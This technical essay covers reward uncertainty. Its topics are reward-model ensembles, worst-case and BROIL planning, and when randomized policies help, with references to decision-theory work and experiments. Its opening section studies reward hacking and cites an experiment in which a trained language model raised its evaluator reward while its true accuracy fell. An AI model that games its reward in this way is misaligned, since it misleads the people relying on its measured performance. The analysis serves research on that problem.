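Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. Write each of J reward models' errors as c + uⱼ, where c is the shared part and the separate parts uⱼ are independent with equal variance. The error of the ensemble's mean has variance

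Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while the expected disagreement between the models is Var(u)(J − 1)/J, which doesn't contain c. Disagreement can therefore be low when the mean is badly wrong, or high when the separate errors largely cancel. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal the shared error. If we add any amount to a response's true quality and subtract it from the shared error, every score stays the same.

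Adding more reward models helps little if their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to 1.98. Searching more responses gives the remaining error more chances to affect which one is selected. When K responses are searched, Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on how much the selected response's score overstates its quality grows with the square root of log K. Going from 16 responses to 512 raises this part of the limit by 50%.

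*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. If the reward models are unbiased, a language model trained on their mean achieves a true reward that approaches the best possible value as the ensemble grows. The gap shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the number of reward models. If the reward models share a bias, training converges to the policy that is best for the biased mean.

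An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows a similar failure in practice. A language model was trained on GSM8K problems, and its reward was the average judgement of four evaluators (the model itself and three fixed models from other developers). This reward was smoother than one from a single evaluator, and accuracy rose at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The experiment didn't penalize disagreement among the evaluators, so it doesn't show whether a penalty would have delayed the decline.

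Faulty feedback can also do more damage when training concentrates on bad outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that maximizes CVaR over chance outcomes while an adversary flips some of the human comparisons it learns from. In their upper bound on the agent's total loss, the term for ordinary noise scales with one over the square root of the tail share, and the term for flipped comparisons scales with one over the tail share. Moving from the plain average to a tail share of 0.05 multiplies the noise term by about 4.5 and the flipped-comparison term by 20.

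Detecting an error shared by all the reward models in an ensemble requires outside information or further assumptions about the errors, and an outside check has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in a single check looks exactly like a shared error. They propose using two checks with independent errors, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate judge, and measuring how the apparent errors under one check vary with those under the other. The noise in the checks then cancels on average, leaving the shared error.

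## When the best policy is a random one

An agent that plans for the mean reward never needs to randomize. In the running example, worst-case planning, BROIL and the exponential rule all had the robot choose randomly between routes A and B at their more cautious settings, while the per-step minimum and the effective reward for language models led to a fixed choice. Whether a method randomizes depends on the shape of the score as a function of the policy, and on whether the agent averages over its own random choice before or after it applies the cautious rule.

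### Corners and ridges

Each of the robot's policies can be plotted as a point on a chart, with its return under H1 on the horizontal axis and its return under H2 on the vertical axis. Route A is at (10, 0), route B at (0, 8) and waiting at (3, 3). A policy that chooses among these at random is at a weighted average of their points, so the possible policies fill a triangle. Waiting is the corner nearest the origin, and the edge from A to B faces away from the origin.

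Policies with the same average return lie on a straight line that falls 1.5 units for each unit it moves to the right, because the posterior gives H1 1.5 times the weight of H2. As this line moves outward, it last touches the triangle at corner A. Policies with the same lowest return lie on an L-shaped line whose bend is on the diagonal, where both returns are equal. As the L moves outward, it last touches the triangle where the diagonal crosses the edge from A to B. That point is (4.44, 4.44), the policy that takes A with probability 4/9. Waiting is also on the diagonal, but it guarantees only 3.

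In larger problems, the polytope of occupancy measures replaces the triangle, and the average return still peaks at a corner. The lowest return is the minimum of several linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and concave. Between any two occupancy measures, it never falls below the straight line joining their scores. Its highest point may therefore lie away from the corners, though it can also be at one. CVaR and BROIL's score have the same shape because each is the lowest average return over a set of beliefs.

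### A game against a chooser of rewards

In 2007, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, gave a way to tell when the peak lies between corners. They treat worst-case planning as a zero-sum game. The learner picks a mixed policy ψ, which selects one deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it from then on. An opponent picks the reward weights w, which are non-negative and sum to one. The learner's payoff is its margin over the demonstrator, and the value of the game is

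v* = max over ψ of min over w of ( w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E )

= min over w of max over ψ of ( w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ).

The second line follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the order of play doesn't affect the value as long as both sides can mix. The second line also shows that v* is never negative, because once the weights are fixed, the learner faces an ordinary planning problem. Some deterministic policy is optimal for that problem and so does at least as well as the demonstrator.

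Without a demonstrator, μ_E drops out and the game reduces to maximizing the robot's worst-case expected reward. If the opponent puts weight q on H1, the robot's best reply has an expected reward equal to the largest of 10q, 8(1 − q) and 3. The opponent minimizes this at q = 4/9, where it is about 4.44. The robot's 4/9 mixture guarantees the same amount, so this is the game's value.

Randomizing therefore improves the worst case exactly when no deterministic policy attains the game's value. A deterministic policy attains it if the opponent can choose a belief that is the worst one for that policy and to which that policy is the best reply. In the example, A and B each guarantee 0 and waiting guarantees 3, so the coin raises the best guarantee by 1.44.

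The same test works for BROIL if the opponent can choose only from the set of reweighted posteriors. The mixture is best when that set extends to both sides of 4/9. For a tail share of 0.05, this happens when λ is below the threshold of 0.74 found earlier. At λ = 0, the tail share s has a threshold of 0.72, where the highest permitted probability of H2, 0.4/s, reaches 5/9.

A direct calculation agrees. The CVaR of route A is 4.29 at a tail share of 0.70, below the mixture's 4.44, and 4.67 at 0.75, above it. A robot can therefore hedge even when it averages over the worst 70% of its posterior, which is not extreme caution. The threshold also depends on λ, and at λ = 0.5 the robot hedges only if the tail share is below 0.56.

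### Finding the mixture by repeated play

The game has one column for every deterministic policy, and a grid with 64 cells and four moves has about 3 × 10^38 such policies. Syed and Schapire's MWAL algorithm avoids listing them all. In each round, it finds the best policy for the current feature weights, then lowers each weight more the better the policy did on that feature. This shifts relative weight towards the features on which the policy did poorly. After T rounds, it returns a mixture that selects each of the T policies with probability 1/T. The number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

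In the running example, candidate rewards take the place of features, and H1 and H2 start with equal weights. After each round, the update multiplies each candidate's weight by exp(−0.05 × the return the robot just earned under it), then rescales the weights. The robot's best replies are A, B, A, B, A, B, B, A, B, after which the weights are equal again and the cycle repeats. Four of the nine replies are A, so the average over the cycle is exactly the 4/9 mixture.

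Each reply in this cycle is deterministic and has a worst case of 0. The guarantee holds only for the average of the replies, so someone who stops the algorithm and keeps only the latest policy loses it. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee by itself, since an average can't exceed all its parts. But which one does depends on the true reward (A if H1 is true, B if H2 is true), so this doesn't help a robot that has to pick one in advance.

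The MWAL experiment used a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. MWAL learned to drive equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly, tried to hit cars and left the road. MWAL learned from this demonstrator to drive at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road, and it did the same with no demonstrator. These gains come from telling the algorithm in advance which features are good, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mixing policies.

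A year later, *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Schapire and Bowling, 2008) replaced repeated play with a linear program. This method, LPAL, ran up to a hundred times faster, and Brown and colleagues later used it for comparison. It returns a stationary policy, which chooses an action at random at each decision, whereas a mixed policy chooses one of its component policies at random at the start. Every mixed policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected return under every candidate reward function. The counterpart's action probabilities come from averaging the occupancy measures of the component policies, then dividing each entry by the total for its state.

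Policies with the same expected return can differ widely in spread. Suppose the robot chooses between A and B at every step, forever, with γ = 0.9, and H1 is true. Under both versions of the 4/9 mixture, the expected total is 44.4. If the robot flips one coin at the start and sticks with the result, the total is either 100 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 50. If it flips a new coin at every step, the standard deviation is about 11. None of the rules that use only the occupancy measure can distinguish these two policies.

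### How much randomness a plan needs

BROIL's linear program also limits how many extra actions a hedging policy needs. The argument below derives this limit from the program, but Brown and colleagues do not state it as a theorem.

Leave out any states that the policy never visits. Let S be the number of states that remain, M the number of entries in their occupancy measure, and N the number of candidate rewards. The program has M + N + 1 variables: the M entries, one shortfall zᵢ per candidate, and the cut-off σ. A linear program with a best solution has one at a corner of its feasible region, where at least as many independent constraints hold exactly as there are variables. For λ below 1, these constraints come from three places:

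- The balance conditions supply S.
- Each candidate supplies one, because the solver sets its shortfall either to zero or to σ minus the return. A candidate whose return is exactly σ supplies two, because both statements are then true. If k candidates tie at the cut-off in this way, the total is N + k.
- Entries of the occupancy measure that equal zero supply the rest.

At least M + N + 1 − S − (N + k) = M − S − k + 1 entries are therefore zero, and at most S + k − 1 are positive. Every visited state has at least one positive entry, so the whole plan contains at most k − 1 extra actions.

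If only one candidate is at the cut-off, the corner solution is deterministic. In the running example, the return is 4.44 under both candidates, so k = 2 and the robot uses one extra action. In the machine-replacement problem, the policy at λ = 0 randomized in two of the four states. If the solver returned a corner solution, at least three of the 2,000 sampled rewards must have tied at the cut-off.

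A second limit on the number of extra actions applies when rewards are weighted sums of d features. The tie conditions then involve only the d feature counts and σ, so at most d + 1 of them can be independent, and a corner solution has at most d extra actions however many candidates tie. On a grid with only red and white cells, two extra actions are enough for the plain form of BROIL, even with thousands of samples. Cautious plans can therefore be almost entirely deterministic. Some solvers stop in the middle of a set of equally good solutions instead of at a corner, and may return a policy that randomizes more than necessary.

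Safety limits can also make a random policy best. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* that planning against the worst reward and planning under safety limits are two cases of one problem. In the second case, the opponent sets the penalty for exceeding each limit. For example, if a robot may use 4 units of battery on average, and its better route uses 6 while waiting uses none, it does best to take the route with probability 2/3 and otherwise wait. By the same counting argument, a plan that just meets K limits can require up to K extra actions.

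### What makes the coin unnecessary

Many cautious planners never randomize, because something else in the problem provides the same benefit or because randomizing wouldn't help. In the simplest case, one action is best under every candidate reward function. If route A returned 9 under H2 instead of 0, for example, the opponent couldn't make another route better. Randomizing also doesn't help when one action is best under every permitted belief, as route A was at BROIL's milder setting.

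Hedging also disappears if one candidate gives the lowest return under every policy. The opponent then always picks that candidate, and the robot plans for it alone. Subtracting 100 from every return under H1 had this effect. The earlier H3 was worth −20 whatever the robot did. When all policies tie under the worst candidate in this way, every policy is optimal for a worst-case planner, including the deterministic ones. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, studies a stricter standard for such ties, lexicographic optimality, which favours strategies that also take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Here the opponent would make a mistake by picking H1 or H2, and the 4/9 mixture does best against those mistakes.

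A good compromise action can also remove the need to randomize. Waiting is currently worth 3, less than the mixture's 4.44. If it were worth 5 under both candidates, its point on the chart would lie beyond the edge from A to B, and the robot would always wait. Randomizing can still help when the compromise is worth more under one candidate than the other. If waiting were worth 4 under H1 and 6 under H2, the robot could raise its worst case from 4 to 5 by taking route A one time in six and waiting otherwise.

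In CartPole, the centre of the track was a perfect compromise because it earned zero under every candidate reward function. Spending half the time at position −1 and half at +1 also earns zero on average, so randomizing between them has no advantage over staying at the centre. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019) prove a general version in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*. If any weighted average of two options is itself an option, and the measure of risk is convex, then the best fixed choice is as good as the best random one. For example, an investor who can put half the money into each of two funds has no reason to pick one at random. This result requires the averaged option to produce the average of the two outcomes. A car can pass a tree safely on the left or the right, but steering halfway between the two would make it hit the tree.

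A robot that chooses repeatedly can alternate between routes instead of randomizing. The sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, B, A, B, which came from repeated play, also works as a fixed plan for nine trips. Without discounting, it returns 40 under each candidate, or 4.44 per trip. With only two trips, "A, then B" guarantees 8, while the best random plan guarantees 8.89, so alternation gets most of the benefit. If the trips go on forever and the discount factor γ is at least 1/2, a fixed schedule can match the mixture exactly if the robot takes A whenever this wouldn't push the discounted share of its trips on route A above 4/9.

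The robot can alternate only if it remembers which trip it is on. The linear program assumes that a policy depends only on the current state, so when every trip looks the same, it returns a coin flip instead. If the state included the trip number, the program could find the alternating schedule. Part of the randomness in a cautious policy may therefore make up for missing memory, and an engineer can sometimes remove it by adding that memory to the state.

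Finally, under the per-step minimum, randomizing gains nothing if the planner takes the minimum separately for every action, because the problem is then ordinary planning with pessimistic rewards. In the running example these rewards are 0, 0 and 3, so the robot waits. If the planner instead averages over the possible actions in each state and then takes the minimum over candidates, the 4/9 mixture scores 4.44 within that single step. Hedging then beats waiting, even though the planner still takes a minimum at every step.

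### Caution about realized outcomes

The order of averaging and applying the cautious rule also matters for CVaR. An agent can average over its coin within each candidate reward and then apply the rule (averaging before the worst case). It can instead apply the rule to each action the coin may select and then average the scores (averaging after the worst case). It can also pool the coin with all other sources of luck into one distribution of outcomes and apply CVaR to that.

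The table shows the scores for a fair coin toss between routes A and B, calculated in all three ways, with a tail share of 0.5. Waiting scores 3 in every row.

| Treatment of the coin | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the worst case | Returns of 5 under H1 and 4 under H2, then CVaR | 4.2 |
| Average after the worst case | CVaR of 2 for A and 0 for B, then the average | 1 |
| Pool the coin with the reward | 10 with probability 0.3, 8 with 0.2, 0 with 0.5, then CVaR | 0 |

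The toss is better than waiting only under the first treatment. If the agent finds each action's worst-case score and then averages, a coin toss can never beat the best of the actions it chooses between, because an average can't exceed the highest score in it. Delage and colleagues show that the same is true of pooling when the agent uses CVaR and knows the probabilities.

The proof for CVaR takes a few lines. Let X and Y be the outcomes of two actions, and let the coin select X with probability θ. For any threshold σ, the expected shortfall of the pooled outcome is the weighted average of the two separate shortfalls. By the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, the pooled CVaR is therefore

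max over σ of ( θ f(σ) + (1 − θ) g(σ) ),

where f(σ) = σ − E[(σ − X)₊] / (1 − α), and g is the same expression for Y. One threshold has to serve both parts. Letting each part have its own best threshold can only raise the total, so

CVaR of the toss ≤ θ CVaR[X] + (1 − θ) CVaR[Y] ≤ the larger of the two.

Adding a multiple of the mean changes nothing, because the mean of the toss is the weighted average of the two means. Hedging would therefore never improve a BROIL score that pooled the coin with the reward.

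Randomizing can even make CVaR worse. Delage and colleagues give the example of a certain loss of 1 and a gamble that loses 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise loses nothing. If CVaR is the average over the worst half of outcomes, it is −1 for each option but −1.25 for a fair coin toss between them.

BROIL reverses the inequality because it averages first. If two policies return xᵢ and yᵢ under candidate i, their mixture returns θxᵢ + (1 − θ)yᵢ there, and a surplus from one can cancel a shortfall from the other before the formula counts any shortfall at all. To see this in the formula, let σ and σ′ be the best thresholds for the two policies, and give the mixture the threshold θσ + (1 − θ)σ′. Its shortfall under candidate i is then at most

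θ(σ − xᵢ)₊ + (1 − θ)(σ′ − yᵢ)₊,

so its CVaR is at least the weighted average of the two separate CVaRs. BROIL's hedging thus comes from applying CVaR to expected returns, and CVaR applied to what actually happens would remove it.

*Aggregate then evaluate*, a paper on choice under ambiguity by Van Oosten and Wang (2025), makes a similar distinction between models of decision-making. Some evaluate an act under each plausible set of probabilities and then combine the results, while others combine the probabilities first and then evaluate the act. BROIL is of the first kind if we treat each candidate reward like one plausible set of probabilities, while pooling is closer to the second.

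When CVaR is applied to pooled outcomes with known probabilities, tossing a coin between two options never has a lower risk than the less risky of the two. Delage and colleagues call risk measures with this property randomization-proof, and prove that other common measures have it too: expected utility, value at risk, the entropic risk measure, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Some respectable measures lack this property. In one of their examples, a manager must pick one of five projects and wants to minimize risk, defined as the average squared shortfall below the mean, minus the mean. Amounts are in millions of dollars. With equal probability, project 1 earns 0.45 or 0.59, and project 4 loses 0.10 or earns 5.39. Project 1 alone has a risk of −0.52, and project 4 alone has a risk of 1.13. The best single choice, project 2, has a risk of −0.53, but choosing project 1 with probability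 0.81 and project 4 otherwise lowers the risk to −0.69.

The coin helps because the manager measures shortfalls from a mean that the coin changes. Project 4's bad outcome is 2.75 below its own mean but only 1.02 below the mean of the mixture. This gain does not come from offsetting one uncertainty against another, and it disappears if the manager measures shortfalls from a fixed target.

Whether randomizing helps also depends on the risk measure when it is applied one step at a time. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (Çavuş and Ruszczyński, 2012) adds each step's cost to the risk of everything that follows, and illustrates the method with the timing of an organ transplant. For a single step, it offers CVaR, under another name, and a second measure that penalizes costs above the mean. The results of Delage and colleagues apply directly to problems with only one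 step. They show that when risk is measured over the coin flip and the outcome together, randomizing never helps under CVaR but can help under the second measure.

### Why unknown probabilities change the answer

The results for pooled outcomes assume that the agent knows the probabilities. Delage and colleagues also consider an agent that has only a set of possible distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. For every such rule that meets a mild continuity condition, they construct a problem in which a random choice beats every fixed one.

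Their construction uses an urn with balls of K colours in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the colours match and winning $1 otherwise. All the balls might be the colour the player names, so the worst case for any fixed choice is a certain loss. If the player instead picks the colour by rolling a fair K-sided die, the chance of a match is 1/K whatever the urn contains. With 100 colours, the player wins 99% of the time. As K grows, the random choice becomes almost as good as a certain gain of $1, and the continuity condition ensures that it is eventually better than a certain loss.

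The coin helps because the fixed choices have different worst distributions, while the random choice is scored under a single distribution at a time. This is the same game as the one against a chooser of rewards, except that the opponent chooses the urn's contents. BROIL can hedge for the same reason, even though it starts from one posterior. Its score is a worst case over reweighted versions of that posterior, so the theorem for a single known distribution doesn't apply.

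The theorem shows that randomizing can help under any such rule, but not that it usually does. In a version of the project example with uncertain probabilities, the best single project has a worst-case mean of $0.50 million, and the best random choice among three projects has one of $1.48 million. Gains seem to be smaller in larger problems. Sadana and Delage (2020), in *The Value of Randomized Strategies in Distributionally Robust Risk Averse Network Interdiction*, studied an agency that closes routes to reduce smuggling. A fixed plan was often optimal. Where a random plan was better, it improved the agency's worst-case CVaR by 4% on average.

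Sadana and Delage pool the agency's coin with the traffic on the routes, and they show by example why the alternative worries them. Suppose two tunnels each carry 10 units of traffic and a bridge carries 9, and the agency can close two of the three. Repairs will reduce the traffic in one tunnel by 6, but nobody knows which. Snow will reduce the traffic on the bridge by 6 with probability 0.5. (The paper uses symbols, and these numbers satisfy its conditions.)

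If the agency closes both tunnels, the remaining traffic is 9 or 3 with equal probability. If it closes the bridge and a tunnel chosen by a fair coin, the remaining traffic is 10 or 4 with equal probability, whichever tunnel is under repair. The second plan is worse. But if the agency averages over its coin first, it calculates an expected remaining traffic of 7 in both repair scenarios, compared with a bad case of 9 for the first plan, so it chooses the second. This happens because averaging first removes the risk from the agency's own coin but not the risk from the snow.

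BROIL would avoid this exact mistake because it averages over random events in the world as well as over its coin. It would count the snow as an average flow of 6 and close both tunnels. But it still treats its coin differently from uncertainty about the reward. If the bridge's 50% chance of a bad result came from two equally likely candidate rewards instead of snow, the same preference for the coin could arise.

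### Randomness with other causes

A policy can be random for reasons other than hedging. Many learning methods add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping action probabilities spread out, so that the agent explores or avoids committing too early. With this bonus, an agent that plans for the mean reward in a one-step problem takes each action with probability proportional to exp(mean reward / T), where T sets the size of the bonus. In the running example with T = 5, the robot takes A with probability 0.47, takes B with probability 0.27 and waits with probability 0.26.

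The policy chooses A with a probability close to the 4/9 of the worst-case mixture, but it gives little protection. Its return is 5.5 under H1 and 2.9 under H2, so its worst case is slightly below that of always waiting. A hedging policy chooses its probabilities to balance the returns across candidate reward functions, whereas the probabilities produced by the entropy bonus depend only on the mean rewards. The bonus also makes the robot wait a quarter of the time, although the best hedge never waits.

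A policy can also be random because it has to match a demonstrator's feature counts. If the demonstrator waited on half the occasions and took route B on the others, a method that has to reproduce those counts will do the same, whatever the posterior probabilities of H1 and H2. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning combines this cause with the previous one, which explains its erratic moves on the red-and-white grid.

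LPAL is harder to classify. On that grid it also tried to match the demonstrator's counts, but it did so as the solution to a game against an opponent that chooses the reward and can pick even rewards that the demonstration has made very improbable. BROIL's opponent can only reweight the posterior, so BROIL did not need to match the counts.

An engineer can tell these causes apart by replacing the posterior with a single candidate reward and planning again. Randomness from hedging then disappears, since the opponent has only one reward to choose and some deterministic policy is optimal for it, while randomness from an entropy bonus or feature matching remains. A similar test shows that the machine-replacement policy's random repairs come from caution, because they vanish at λ = 1. These tests are less clear for policies trained by gradient methods such as PG-BROIL, because training usually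 leaves some exploratory randomness in the actions. For those policies, it is more informative to compute the return under each candidate near the cut-off and see whether shifting the action probabilities in either direction lowers the score.

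## Whether a coin toss protects against the wrong reward

The robot with three options raises its worst expected return from 3 to 4.44 by taking route A with probability 4/9 and route B otherwise. But on any single trip it earns 10, 8 or nothing, and slightly more than half the time it earns nothing, so it isn't obvious that the coin toss protects anyone.

### The argument, step by step

The case for hedging has three steps:

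1. One candidate reward is true, and the robot's coin can't change which one.
2. Under each candidate, the mixture has an acceptable expected return.
3. The mixture is therefore safe, whichever candidate is true.

The first step holds in most reward-learning problems, because the robot's coin toss doesn't affect whether Alice minds lava. The step also requires the coin to be independent of the truth, a condition that Zollman (2020) places on every randomizing device in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*. The step would fail if a rival watched the coin land and then blocked the route it selected.

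The arithmetic in the second step is correct, but whether 4.44 is acceptable depends on what the reward numbers mean. Suppose Alice set them with standard gambles, as described earlier. Her choices between lotteries then fixed the scale, so if H1 is true, a 4/9 chance of 10 is exactly as good to her as a certain 4.44, and the expected return is the right measure even for a single trip. This may not hold if an engineer wrote the numbers down or a program inferred them from choices involving no risk.

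The third step is where the argument fails, because "safe" normally describes what happens and not an average of what might happen. These are the possible results:

| True reward | Coin selects A (probability 4/9) | Coin selects B (probability 5/9) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 10 | 0 | 4.44 |
| H2 | 0 | 8 | 4.44 |

With the posterior of 0.6 and 0.4, the coin toss has a 0.6 × 5/9 + 0.4 × 4/9, or about 0.51, chance of earning nothing. That is higher than the 0.4 chance for a robot that always takes route A and the zero chance for one that waits. Compared with always taking A, the coin toss lowers the chance of earning nothing from 1 to 4/9 if H2 is true, but raises it from 0 to 5/9 if H1 is true.

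Worst-case planning does account for how bad the wrong route is. If the wrong route lost L instead of earning nothing, the best mixture of A and B would have an expected return of (80 − L²) / (18 + 2L) under both candidates. When L exceeds about 2.9, this return falls below 3 and the robot waits. When L is 2, the expected return is 3.45, so the robot still tosses the coin and ends up with −2 about half the time.

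### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa gave the best-known argument for the coin in 1961, in a reply to Ellsberg. It concerns someone who would rather bet on the urn with 50 black and 50 red balls than on the urn with an unknown mixture. Raiffa suggested tossing a fair coin and betting on the unknown urn, on black for heads and on red for tails. Whichever color is drawn, the bet wins with probability 1/2. The chance of winning is the same as with the known urn, so there seems to be no reason to prefer that urn.

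Raiffa meant this as a criticism of ambiguity aversion. Dominiak and Schnedler (2009) point out in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization* that a person can accept the argument and still be ambiguity-averse, by valuing the coin toss more than a bet on either colour. Many of the economic models assume this preference through the uncertainty aversion axiom.

If the robot chooses its route by tossing a fair coin, it takes the right one with probability 1/2, whichever reward is true. The toss replaces an unknown chance with a known one, so it removes ambiguity but not risk. Someone who trusts the posterior has a better option in route A, which is right with probability 0.6 under that posterior.

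Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, finds three problems with Raiffa's argument. First, Raiffa assumes the person evaluates the coin toss separately for each colour of ball, although evaluating it separately for heads and tails is just as natural. Second, the argument works only if the person can choose which colour to bet on, and Ellsberg's questions didn't offer that choice. (The robot likewise can't hedge if route B is closed.) Third, Raiffa assumes the person will abide by the toss.

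### Tossing before or after the state is settled

Economists deal with the first of these problems by asking whether the coin is tossed before or after the state is settled. In ex post randomization, it is tossed afterwards, so each state comes with a lottery whose odds are known. In ex ante randomization, it is tossed first to select an act, and the person then faces whatever ambiguity that act involves. Averaging over the coin's outcomes before taking the worst case treats the toss as ex post, while averaging after taking the worst case treats it as ex ante.

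Saito combines the two in one formula:

score = δ × (worst case of the averaged returns) + (1 − δ) × (average of the separate worst cases).

The weight δ measures how far the person believes that randomizing removes the effects of ambiguity. Raiffa's argument requires δ = 1. In the running example with every belief allowed, the 4/9 mixture has a worst case of 4.44 by the first method and 0 by the second, so it scores 4.44δ. It beats waiting only if δ is above 0.675. At BROIL's cautious setting (λ = 0.5 and α = 0.95), where routes A and B score 3 and 1.6 on their own, the threshold falls to 0.35.

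In Ke and Zhang's model (*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, 2020), a coin toss gives partial protection because of the order of moves. Nature chooses a scenario, which is a set of probability distributions, before the person moves, and chooses one distribution from that set afterwards. The coin toss can hedge against the choice of scenario but not against the later choice of distribution.

An invented case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the probability of H1 is between 0.6 and 0.9 in one scenario and between 0.2 and 0.5 in the other. Within each scenario, we take the worst case for each route and then average over the coin:

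| Scenario | Worst case of A | Worst case of B | Average for the 4/9 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 likely | 6 | 0.8 | 3.11 |
| H1 unlikely | 2 | 4 | 3.11 |

The mixture scores 3.11, slightly more than waiting. With the same beliefs, averaging before taking the worst case would give 4.44, and averaging afterwards would give 1.33.

Akita and Nakamura describe someone who dislikes tossing a coin first. In their example, one bet is on whether the temperature in Athens will reach 20°C, and the other is on whether Beijing's will. A person who holds one bet needs to think about only one city, but a person who will toss a coin between the bets has to think about both and will still hold an ambiguous bet after the toss. In their model, the person can narrow the range of probabilities, but doing so takes effort.

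Suppose either bet is worth 30 without any thought and 45 after thinking about its city, but the effort of thinking about each city subtracts 5. A single bet is then worth 40. The coin toss is worth 35 if the person thinks about both cities, and less otherwise.

Of these models, Ke and Zhang's comes closest to settling which treatment suits a robot. If the designer's aims exist before the robot tosses its coin, the true reward is part of the scenario, nothing remains for nature to choose, and the mixture earns its full score of 4.44. The objection about timing is so far weaker for an unknown reward than for next week's weather. It is stronger if people form their preferences only after seeing what the robot has done. Even when the aims come first, the robot still earns nothing on about half its trips.

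### After the coin has landed

Zollman objects that once the agent sees the result, it values that result less than the toss. In one of his examples, which is close to reward uncertainty, a traveller has to choose between an early flight that guarantees he arrives in time for a talk and a later one that leaves him the morning with his family. He doesn't know how to weigh career against family. If he allows every weighting, each flight has a worst-case value of 0, while a fair coin toss is worth 0.5 under all of them, so he prefers the toss to either flight. But once he learns which flight the coin has selected, he has only that flight's worst-case value of 0. He would rather not have looked, and he has a reason to toss again.

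The robot is in the same position. Before the toss, its worst expected return is 4.44, but once it learns that the coin selected route A, its worst return is 0. If it can plan again, it will reject every result and toss again. If it can't toss again but can still wait, it will wait, for a return of 3. It would therefore give up as much as 1.44 units of return under either candidate to have the route carried out without seeing the coin. An agent that maximizes average reward would never give up reward to avoid free information, because it tosses a coin only between options it considers equally good.

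One reply is to make the toss binding. People can ask a third party to toss the coin and carry out the result. An engineer can have the robot draw a random number and follow the selected route without replanning. This stops the endless tossing, but it doesn't change the table of results.

It can also stop the robot from responding to new evidence about the reward. The coin's result contains no information about the reward, so it shouldn't make the robot change its plan, but new evidence sometimes should. Software that calculates a new plan whenever the posterior changes doesn't separate the two. Suppose the robot has just set off on route A, can still turn back without losing anything, and sees something that lowers the probability of H1 from 0.6 to 0.59. A worst-case planner calculates the same mixture as before and tosses again, so evidence that hardly matters makes the robot turn back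 with probability 5/9.

Another reply is that caution should apply to whole policies, not single acts. The robot chose the mixture for its expected returns and learned nothing about H1 and H2 from the toss, so it has no reason to reconsider. This reply is consistent, but it makes the right action depend on how the robot reached its current position. Two robots could be at the start of route A with the same evidence and prospects, one sent there by its own coin toss and the other by a clerical error. Under this reply, the first should carry on and the second should make a new plan, although they face the same choice.

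Zollman concludes that any theory that prefers a random mixture of options to each option alone has to deal with incoherence over time. He finds the same difficulty with fairness. A father who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert may toss a coin to treat them equally, but after the toss one child is still left out and may ask for another toss. The comparison also suggests that hedging on a single trip gives each candidate reward a chance of being the one the robot acts on, which is closer to fairness between the candidates than to protection from a bad result.

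### Whether people choose the coin

If ambiguity-averse people welcomed Raiffa's coin, that would be some evidence that the people affected by a robot's choice would accept a hedge on their behalf. Dominiak and Schnedler tested this with two urns, each holding 20 white and yellow balls. One held ten of each colour, and the contents of the other were unknown. Subjects were offered bets that paid 100 units of experimental money if the right colour was drawn. One bet, the "chameleon ticket", became a bet on yellow in the unknown urn if a coin landed heads and a bet on white if it landed tails. For each bet, subjects made 20 choices between the bet and a sure payment that rose from 2.5 to 97.5. The payment at which a subject stopped preferring the bet measured the bet's value to them.

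The experimenters paid for every choice and made a separate draw for each bet. Many experiments pay for only one choice, selected at random, but this adds a coin toss that ambiguity-averse subjects did not choose.

Dominiak and Schnedler found no positive link between ambiguity aversion and a liking for randomization. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, reports that of their 35 ambiguity-averse subjects, 6 valued the chameleon ticket above the plain bets, 17 were neutral and 12 valued it below them. Of the 14 ambiguity-neutral subjects, 12 were also neutral towards the coin. Saito also cites a 2010 field experiment by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker that did find a liking for tossing first, so the evidence is mixed.

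Subjects may not have seen how the coin helps, so Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, explained it to some of them. Each student made one choice, for a prize of $10. A bet on white won with a known probability of 49%, while bets on green or yellow depended on an urn of 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mixture. Some groups could also let a coin choose between green and yellow, which someone else tossed after drawing the balls. The coin wins with probability 50% whatever the urn contains, so choosing white when the coin is available is a mistake under the standard models of ambiguity aversion.

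Before choosing, some groups watched short videos. The first described the coin's odds for each colour of ball and concluded that it wins half the time either way. The second described the situation after heads and after tails, and concluded that the chance of winning is unknown either way. These are the two ways of evaluating the coin that Saito describes. The table gives the percentage who chose each bet, with 44 to 60 students in each row:

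| Group | White | Green or yellow | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin, no video | 45 | 55 | – |
| No coin, both videos | 58 | 42 | – |
| Coin, no video | 37 | 37 | 26 |
| Coin, first video | 29 | 4 | 67 |
| Coin, second video | 41 | 18 | 41 |
| Coin, both videos | 23 | 21 | 55 |

Without an explanation, adding the coin didn't significantly reduce the share who chose white. With both videos, people chose white far less often when the coin was available, though Kuzmics and colleagues decided on that comparison only after seeing the data. They conclude that many people would want a way to commit to a random choice once they had thought about it.

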